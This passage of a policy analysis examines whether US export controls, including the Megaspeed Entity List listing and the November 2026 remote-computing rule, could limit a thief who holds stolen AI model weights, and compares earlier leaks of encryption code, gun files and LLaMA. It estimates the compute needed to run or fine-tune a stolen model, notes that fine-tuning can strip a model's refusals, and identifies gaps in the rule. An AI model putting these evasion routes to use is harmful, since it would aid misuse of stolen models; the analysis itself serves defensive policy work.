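The diplomatic argument against listing is probably strongest for DeepSeek itself. Listing a famous national company would openly provoke Beijing, and the chip controls already restrict much of what DeepSeek wants to buy from American suppliers. The case for listing an unknown dealer in drone parts is stronger, because Beijing has less reason to make an issue of it and the listing would give suppliers a warning they don't already have. A policy of listing almost nobody treats both cases the same.

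The pause may have been less serious than it looked. BIS told Reuters that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools" every day, and some, such as is-informed letters, are private. Officials could have privately warned the main suppliers of every company on the waiting list, though BIS has not said that they did.

### Seven companies around Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and became a large buyer of Nvidia's AI chips. The Commerce and Justice departments described what they had done about Megaspeed in a joint statement of November 17, 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) published the statement with the remark that it does not usually comment on open investigations. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the main points. Other dates in the table come from the listing rule and press reports.

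| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list; Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspect a site and interview the chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
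| November 17, 2026 | The two departments publish their statement |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies, with effect the same day |

The seven entries carry the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as Jinhua's. Goods already on their way could still arrive under the old terms until December 23. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing items to unauthorised users. In the rule, as in the Jinhua listing, BIS does not accuse anyone of a completed violation. It also does not identify any diverted chips or any buyer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against it as of November 24.

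One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). It promised to "seek all legal avenues".

Singapore corporate records show that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the money as a deposit on computing power that Megaspeed would rent to Alibaba, and said young data-centre companies normally wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

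If that is all that happened, Apex may have done nothing unlawful. For years BIS held that renting computers to a foreign customer is not an export, and its new rule on remote computing took effect only four days before the listing. Commerce may know more than it has published, but the risk standard lets it list a company without publishing what it knows, so Alibaba is trying to refute an accusation whose details it hasn't seen. Its main recourse under the regulations is a petition to the same committee.

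People who had wanted Megaspeed listed disagreed about whether the entry would work. Earlier listings aimed at buyers of AI chips often carried a footnote covering foreign-made products, much like the one BIS added to Jinhua's entry in 2024, but the Megaspeed entries have none. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the entries could block chip sales. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States", and a Commerce official said that existing rules on advanced computing already cover such chips. If so, the footnote would add little for AI chips, though it could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data centre needs.

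### Where the affiliates rule stands

BIS had to name each Megaspeed company separately. Two of the Malaysian companies give the same three addresses, and a third has a unit next door to one of those addresses, so an exporter could have guessed that they were connected. The exporter would still have been free to sell to any company BIS left out, unless it knew that the goods were going to a listed one.

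BIS issued its affiliates rule in September 2025 to solve this problem. The rule covers companies at least half owned by listed ones. It also treats a significant minority stake as a red flag (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). Koren and Spicher estimate that it covered 20,000 additional companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after the Busan meeting Commerce suspended the rule for a year.

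Four days before the one-year suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which adds only two months, to January 10, 2027, and does not explain why. Such a short extension lets the United States keep using the rule as a threat in negotiations with Beijing, which may be its purpose. If BIS does nothing further, the rule will come back into force.

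With the affiliates rule in force, BIS could have listed Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent, and covered every company in which Swiftdata held at least half the shares. That would probably have covered most of the seven, and any subsidiary Swiftdata created later. It would not have covered Apex, because Alibaba is not on the list. The rule also gives the listing of a large company much wider effects. Listing Alibaba would cover everything it majority-owns, which gives officials who worry about retaliation one more reason not to list it.

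Companies use the gap the suspension leaves. Kharon, a risk intelligence company cited by Just Security, has documented listed Chinese technology companies setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

### Legal delay and political delay

Commerce asked Nvidia for its records about 18 months before listing Megaspeed. The law required very little of that time. The committee has 30 days to vote, so an uncontested proposal made in June 2025 could have become a listing that summer. The listing took effect the day BIS filed it.

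Some of the delay was ordinary investigation. Officials need specific facts before they list a company, and corporate records in three countries take time to collect. But a listing requires only reasonable cause. By June 2025 agents had inspected a site and questioned the chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

The criminal case probably explains more. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce put its inquiry on hold when the Justice Department asked for the case. Prosecutors often have good reasons for such a request, since suspects who learn of the government's interest from a public listing may destroy records or leave the country. But these suspects already knew, because agents had visited them. The listing rules also don't require BIS to wait for prosecutors, and it listed Jinhua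 days before the Justice Department announced charges.

China was also a factor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that "many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. Bessent was blaming a rival department during a scandal, so his account deserves some caution, but Trump's defence of Lutnick largely confirms it. A majority of the committee can outvote Commerce, so if Bessent is right about the other departments, either none of them forced a vote or Commerce did not act on the result, as reportedly happened with DeepSeek.

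Nobody outside the government can say how much of the delay was due to the prosecutors and how much to diplomacy. The reason it ended is clearer. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and members of Congress demanded to know why Megaspeed was still not on the list. BIS listed it less than two weeks later. BIS cited no new evidence in the rule, and trade was still a consideration, since Trump was in Asia for a round of summits that same month.

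By then, Nvidia, Megaspeed's most important supplier, had refused to sell to it for 17 months. This private decision had part of the effect of a listing, but it did not bind resellers or anyone else with chips to sell. A developer whose weights had just been stolen might get quicker help in the same way, by persuading a few large suppliers to refuse to sell to a suspect while the government decides whether to list it.

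The week before the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed and imposed interim restrictions on the company. The deadline alone would not have guaranteed a listing, because Commerce could have met it by deciding against one. The interim restrictions are the more useful idea, because the company would go without chips while officials decided. Congress could write the same mechanism for companies credibly accused of stealing a model. It would then have to decide who judges whether an accusation is credible, and how a wrongly accused company gets its suppliers back. The mechanism would also reduce the President's freedom to hold back listings in exchange for concessions from Beijing, a freedom that Lutnick and Kessler appear to have been protecting.

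## The November 2026 rule on remote computing and what a thief could run

If nobody can recover a stolen copy, the government can still try to limit the holder's access to computers. An Entity List entry can do this only to companies that BIS has identified and is willing to name. The rule on remote computing that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts large rentals of advanced chips by any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, whether or not anyone suspects that company of theft. The rule could seriously obstruct a thief who wants to build a new model from a stolen one, but running one copy takes only about one percent of the computing power at which the rule starts to apply.

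### How a rule about chips reaches a rental contract

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that, under this policy, companies such as Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The new rule does not classify these rentals as exports. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

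BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware instead. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts that group at more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and applies to data centres anywhere abroad, although Johnson describes it as restricting data centres in those countries.

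Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia whose main customer is a company in Shenzhen. The chips never enter China, but the distributor needs a licence if it knows about the customer and the rental is large enough. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it may grant one.

A data centre might also buy chips to serve a local bank and take on a Chinese customer two years later. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because a change of end use counts as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because BIS has made an exception to its usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content.

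Data centres that were already supplying such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

### How much computing power is "significant"

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's maximum speed:

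TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200, a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Roughly 760 H200s would exceed the limit. They usually come in servers of eight, so an operator could supply 94 full servers without a licence under this provision, but not 95. If the chips were twice as fast, half as many would reach the limit.

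The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer's chips between two connected buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the connections needed might make the sites "linked". But separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a thief could run some at each site.

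The rule's effect also depends on whether an operator must add its customers' computing power together. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the limit applies to all of an operator's Chinese customers combined, a thief renting a single server could push a busy data centre over it, but if it applies to each customer separately, that server would use little of the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how BIS counts computing power, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

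### Five more countries and a duty to check customers

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the supplier must file these reports monthly.

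The exemption covers only this country-based requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the country-based licence, but section 744.24 still applies if it plans to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. The monthly reports should help BIS count chips, though they cover the companies least likely to knowingly rent to a thief.

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers. They must find out whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau owns part of the customer or controls it, directly or through other companies. This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on headquarters. A Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder might need no licence, but the data centre should still find out about the shareholder.

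These checks require the operator to identify the customer, but not the model the customer runs. The operator often could not identify the model, because a customer can upload an encrypted file and decrypt it only on the rented machine. Still, an operator that has checked its customers properly will have names, ownership records and payment details, which would be valuable to investigators after a theft.

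The main exclusion from section 744.24 is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less dangerous, but the chips that run them can often run a language model too. A company that rented 2,000 chips to recommend videos could move a stolen model onto some of them in an afternoon. The exclusion would not cover that use, but the data centre's operator might notice only a change in the pattern of use.

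BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status for those countries in the export control system. Foreign persons involved in evasion could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. The threats against countries matter because BIS needs help from local police and regulators to find out what is happening inside a foreign data centre.

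### One server to run a model, 29,000 chips to train one

A stolen model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. To run it at a useful speed, the thief needs to hold all the weights in the chips' own fast memory. One server with eight H200s is enough, because it has 1,128 gigabytes of that memory, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter, the thief would need two servers. At half a byte, four chips could hold the model, with some loss of quality.

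One server could also process enough text for a small team searching for software flaws, or for one person who wants laboratory advice. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12 here. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, the server could in principle process 1,600 tokens a second. It would normally be slower, because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would process almost 14 million tokens a day, or roughly ten million English words.

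Training a comparable model from scratch is a very different undertaking. At the same speed per chip, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The table compares these uses with the limit. The public service in it has ten million users a day, each accounting for 5,000 tokens.

| Use | H200 chips | Compared with the limit |
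|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 8 | 1 percent |
| 94 copies at once | 752 | 99 percent |
| The public service | about 2,900 | 3.8 times |
| A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations | about 29,000 | 38 times |

BIS writes that the rule prevents the use of chips "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. This is fair for training, since a customer who stayed just under the limit would need more than ten years to finish the run in the table. But the limit is nearly a hundred times too high to stop a customer from running a single copy of such a model.

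It is less clear whether the rule would prevent mass use. The estimate of 2,900 chips assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. If it uses only 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, as in many current designs, the same service needs about 145 chips in principle. A real service would need more, to handle busy hours and the time lost fetching weights, but it might well stay under the limit. The rule would therefore restrict a thief who wanted to compete with the largest AI companies, but perhaps not one who wanted to run a fairly popular chatbot.

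Retraining also varies widely in size. Fine-tuning the stolen model on ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, using the six-operations rule from the 2025 control. Eight chips could do that arithmetic in a little over five hours. Ordinary training needs several times more memory than running the model, so the thief would need more servers or a method that adjusts only a small set of added numbers. Either way, the thief would stay far below the limit, and ten million tokens of examples is plenty to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The rule restricts the larger retraining that produces a substantially more capable model.

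BIS could lower the limit to cover a single server, but then nearly every small Chinese company that rented eight chips abroad would need a licence. Officials would have to review many ordinary applications, and a thief would probably not submit one. The 12 million limit makes more sense as a measure against Chinese AI laboratories, which were BIS's intended target.

### Thieves outside the rule

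Section 744.24 does not cover a criminal group in a country without a US arms embargo, unless the group is working for a parent organisation in a country under one. A loose group of hackers may have no headquarters. An intelligence service can set up a company abroad with a local director and a plausible business. If the company's real parent is in Beijing, the rule formally applies, but the data centre operator has to discover the connection, and "knowledge" is hard to prove against an operator that made reasonable inquiries and got false answers.

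Data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside section 744.24, because its licence requirement applies only when somebody exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore face a tighter limit on renting chips in Malaysia than in America. Renting in America would be risky for the thief, because American investigators can get a warrant for the server and a court can order the provider to preserve it. But he might accept that risk for a week's work under a false name.

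A thief with his own chips does not need a data centre's services. Sending advanced chips to China already required a licence before November, but that requirement does not affect a server that has been running in Shanghai since last year.

### Why chips are still a chokepoint

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages of supply that users cannot easily avoid and that a government can restrict. He is writing about deliberate publication, but the same reasoning applies to theft because the developer can no longer control the copy in either case.

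Weights are a poor chokepoint after a leak because anyone who has them can supply everyone else. Advanced chips are a much better one because few companies design or make them, each chip is expensive, and buyers cannot copy them. Large numbers of chips also need buildings, electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. A government can therefore limit what people do with a leaked model by controlling the chips, without having to find every copy of the file.

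Another advantage of the November rule is that officials do not need to know about the theft. If a Chinese company secretly acquired a stolen model and tried to rent 5,000 chips in Thailand, the data centre would need a licence even if the American developer had not noticed the theft. The rule would also apply if the company had lawfully downloaded the weights from a public website, or even if it had trained its own harmless model. BIS does not have to identify the thief because the rule restricts everyone with headquarters in the same group of countries.

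Rented chips are probably easier to cut off in an emergency than sold ones, because a provider can close an account the same day, while a sold chip will work for years. Rental also leaves records. These advantages are a reason for some caution about the rule, because a customer who cannot rent in Malaysia may try to buy smuggled chips and install them in China, where no American agency can inspect them or have them switched off. That is slow and expensive for a laboratory that needs 29,000 chips, but it may only be inconvenient for someone who needs eight.

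Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. He may be right, but denying chips to the holder of a stolen model has the more modest aim of delaying its use. A few months' delay could give software companies time to repair the flaws that the model is good at finding, though it would not change which country leads. His argument is still a reason not to expect too much from the controls, since a country with a strong AI industry of its own will have spare computers to run a stolen model.

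### Chips already sold, smuggled or made in China

Enough advanced chips have already left the United States to run many copies of a stolen model. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, about ten times the number in the training example. If controls kept 99.9 percent of them out of a thief's hands, the remaining 300 could still run 37 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

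The main difficulty with using chip controls against theft is that they fail against a single dangerous copy if one server gets through. Stopping most chips is enough against a rival laboratory, because it needs tens of thousands. BIS can at least act on chips already in foreign data centres, because the requirement covers later changes of use and gives existing suppliers a deadline. The country-based controls could already require a licence to resell such a chip or move it to another country, but they did not stop a data centre from renting it out over a network.

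Chips made in China are harder to restrict. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new immersion lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon through a layer of water, are not yet ready for production. But American and allied companies still service chipmaking equipment in China, which Chiu argues speeds up progress on the new tools, and he thinks existing US rules already allow a response. Fujian Jinhua's factory stopped when its foreign engineers left, so servicing may well be the stronger chokepoint for production.

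The November rule covers a different route, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and a foreign factory makes it. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres and therefore need a licence, and it now gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. TechSpot expects this to make it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

None of this would stop someone from running a single copy on Chinese hardware. Sixteen chips with 64 gigabytes each have enough memory for the 1,000-gigabyte file. Even if these chips are much slower than Nvidia's, the copy would just run slowly, whereas a large training run would become much more expensive. Engineers would have to adapt the supporting software, which might take weeks if the thief stole only the weights.

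### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS now has to find out who uses chips over a network as well as who buys them. An inspector can count the servers in a building in Johor, but cannot tell from them whether the customer is a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a company in Hangzhou. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and logs, which the operator holds under another country's law. BIS must also review licence applications for five more countries and decide cases involving existing data centres, while still investigating ordinary smuggling.

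The record so far is not encouraging, as BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after its agents had inspected a site. Whatever the reasons for the delay, a rule against remote computing is of little use against a thief if officials take more than a year to act on what they find. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show how much new licences would add to what better enforcement of existing controls could achieve. The complaint is reasonable, since more licence requirements add work for honest companies and catching smugglers still takes investigators.

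It is also unclear how much Commerce wanted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's term for AI, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts such rules itself and asks other agencies for comments. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, who had also doubted the Megaspeed listing, concluded that Commerce "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The press release shows only who wrote the rule, but McGuire's reading is consistent with Bessent's complaint that Commerce had held up action on chips for months. If McGuire is right, the officials who must now grant licences and pursue violations work for a department that opposed the policy.

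John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's reaction may matter more. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A year earlier, Commerce had suspended its affiliates rule within weeks of issuing it, after China retaliated. If it also suspended section 744.24, a Chinese company that had stolen a model could again rent thousands of chips in most of the world, provided it was not on the Entity List and no other restriction applied.

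## Encryption code, gun blueprints and LLaMA after they reached the internet

BIS can regulate the suppliers of chips and rented servers, but a file on a public website has no fixed supplier. Federal officials ran into this problem with encryption programs in the 1990s and with blueprints for printable guns starting in 2013. Meta ran into it in 2023, when somebody leaked the weights of its LLaMA models. Nobody recovered the files in any of these cases. The disputes over encryption and guns produced much of the law on whether export rules still apply to a file that anyone can download, and on whether the First Amendment protects the people who share it.

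### How the encryption controls gave way

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Someone else posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it soon spread abroad.

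In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. To convict him, they would have had to show that he was responsible for the posting and that putting a file where foreigners could read it was an export. A conviction would not have kept PGP in the country, because it had already spread abroad years earlier.

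The controls also depended on the medium. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Exporting a book required no licence, so two years later volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, went to court because they wanted to post their own encryption source code. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed both cases in a February 2026 opinion that appears in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). In Bernstein's case, a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was expressive, partly because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The panel expressed no opinion on object code. A dissenting judge regarded source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. The full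 court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the case became moot before a new ruling. The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, although it is the one people most often cite for the idea that code is speech.

In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But the judges also held that the government could regulate what code does if the regulation passed "intermediate scrutiny", a moderately demanding test. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules passed.

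By then the Commerce Department had taken over the encryption controls, and in January 2000 it relaxed them. Today a developer can post most encryption source code without a licence, and has to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The government relaxed the controls before any final court ruling required it to, largely because online businesses needed encryption and foreign programmers already had it. Someone who wanted to share a stolen model could not count on similar commercial pressure to loosen the rules.

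### Defense Distributed and the printable gun

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns and gun parts. In May 2013 it posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. By the company's count, people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days.

In a letter that month, the State Department told Defense Distributed that it might have exported controlled technical data without authorisation. The company, which was the best-known source of the files, took them down, but other people had already copied them to file-sharing sites, and the letter did not affect those copies.

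The dispute has continued ever since. Most of the dates below come from the Third Circuit's opinion and from *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | State writes to the company, which removes its files and asks State to rule on which ones need a licence |
| May 2015 | The company sues State in Texas |
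| June 29, 2018 | The two sides sign a settlement |
| July 27, 2018 | State approves the files for release and temporarily drops them from its control list |
| July 31, 2018 | A federal judge in Seattle blocks State's change at the request of several states |
| January 2020 | State and Commerce issue rules that move the files to Commerce's control |
| 2021 | The Ninth Circuit clears the way for the move, which a lower court had blocked |
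| March 2023 | The Texas court dismisses the remaining claims against State, mainly because State no longer controls the files |
| February 12, 2026 | The Third Circuit rules against the company in its challenge to a New Jersey law |

In 2018, the Seattle judge's order came only four days after the State Department's approval. Pennsylvania's attorney general said more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle by the second day. The order could stop the company from posting more, but it did not affect copies people already had.

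Export rules also left Americans largely free to share the files with each other inside the United States. From August to November 2018, Defense Distributed mailed customers USB drives and memory cards. Its website has been running again since 2020 and screens out visitors outside the United States and New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. New Jersey had to pass its own criminal law because federal export controls did not stop a Texas company from supplying customers there.

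The same gap would exist for stolen weights. If one American citizen gives another a copy in Ohio, no export has occurred, even if the EAR restrict sending the file abroad. The handover might still be a crime under other laws, but BIS does not enforce them.

### LLaMA and the copyright notices

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights as a torrent. A torrent needs no central server, because each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others. The number of sources therefore grows as more people download the file, and no single company can stop its distribution.

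The LLaMA files totaled roughly 220 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A trillion-parameter model in a 1,000-gigabyte file would take about 22 hours at the same speed. A modern model's size would slow its spread a little but not prevent it.

Within about a week of the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning the same model to follow instructions.

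Meta sent copyright notices asking GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and models, to remove copies of the weights and a program that downloaded them. Websites have a strong reason to comply, because American copyright law generally protects a host from liability for what its users posted if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. The copyright owner can send a notice without involving a court or the government. Both websites took material down, but the torrent stayed available.

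A copyright takedown notice is probably the quickest legal tool a developer has after a leak, though its basis is doubtful because American copyright protects works by human authors, and an algorithm sets a model's weights. A user who believes the notice is wrong can file a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the developer sues. The developer would then have to persuade a court that it was the author of the weights. Most websites will remove the material without waiting for a court ruling, so even a weak claim can remove many copies.

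Export controls played no part in the LLaMA episode. The control list had no entry for model weights in 2023, so Meta could send LLaMA to most countries without a licence. Even the later ECCN 4E091 would not have covered it, because that entry applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or half of one percent of the threshold. The most visible official response was a June 2023 letter in which two senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risks.

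Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. LLaMA's leak caused no known disaster, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so its leak is poor evidence of what would happen if a model leaked that can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. How fast people copied LLaMA is the more useful lesson, because the speed did not depend on what the model could do.

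### What counts as published

The export regulations generally do not apply to published information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives five examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information;
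- libraries and other collections that the public can use;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public;
- submission to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making the work public if they accept it.

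The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it should not matter whether weights count as one or the other. Once an item is published, it is no longer subject to the EAR, and anyone can send it to any country without a BIS licence. The Entity List no longer prevents a company from giving the file to a listed party, and General Prohibition 10 no longer prevents a data centre from storing it. BIS keeps its restrictions on Americans who support certain weapons and military-intelligence work. It also keeps its controls on chips, which is why Khawam looks for chokepoints there.

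The exclusion can apply to the act of publishing as well as to what happens after it. An older edition of the regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*) included the example of a scientist who wanted to send a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reasoning, a rogue employee in California who uploads a model directly to a public website has not exported anything that BIS controls.

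If an intruder abroad first copies the weights to a private server, any licence requirement applies to the copying, because nobody has published the weights yet. Posting the file a week later would not undo a violation, but it could free everyone who handles the file afterwards from the requirement.

Some leaks would be hard to classify. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), software sold to the public needed no licence if the price did not exceed the cost of producing and distributing it. The current section has no such limit and mentions people who want to "purchase" information. Selling stolen weights to anyone willing to pay might therefore count as publishing them, but selling them privately to three chosen buyers would not. An invitation-only criminal forum lies somewhere between the two. The section also does not explain whether a file still counts as published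 if the host removes it after an hour, although the words "has been made available" suggest that one public release is enough.

### Whether a thief can publish

Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the information public or whether they need the right to do so, which supports treating leaked weights as published. The example about internet posting does not require an intention to publish, although the fifth example does. BIS used the phrase "intentional publication" in its 2025 data-centre guidelines, which shows that it could add such a condition when it wanted one.

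The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about weapons but exclude information in the "public domain". In June 2015 the department proposed to add that data released without authorisation is not in the public domain. It described this as clarifying an existing requirement, because it held that anyone releasing controlled data already needed the government's approval. The department never adopted the amendment.

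Stagg, a New York law firm that specialises in export controls, challenged State's position. It wanted to use published technical data as teaching examples at conferences and on its website, including data the government had never approved for release. State's notice made the firm fear prosecution. A trial judge denied it a preliminary injunction in 2016. Stagg would not describe the data, so the judge assumed the worst case, that somebody had leaked details of a highly sensitive weapon.

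The firm did better on the meaning of the rules when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020). The court held that nothing in the ITAR requires government approval before information in bookstores and libraries counts as public. The State Department's notice to the contrary had "no effect", because an agency cannot interpret an unambiguous regulation to mean something else. The court dismissed the case because Stagg needed no licence and so no longer had anything to fear from the rules.

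The decision is narrow, because Stagg's complaint mentioned only bookstores and libraries and the court declined to consider material from the internet. Whether such material counts as public is a harder question under the ITAR, because their list of public sources includes unlimited release in any form only "after approval" by the relevant department. An unauthorised upload to a website might fail that condition.

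The EAR contain the same category, unlimited distribution in any form, but they name internet posting as an example and do not require anyone's approval. A defendant with leaked weights would therefore have a stronger argument under Commerce's rules than Stagg had under State's.

BIS's best reply would rely on the words "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", because a stolen model is a trade secret that its owner has forbidden everyone to share. But the section treats library books as published even though they carry copyright notices. Trade-secret protection can also disappear once a secret is widely known. A California appeals court reached that result in 2004 for DeCSS, a DVD-unlocking program that had spread across the internet.

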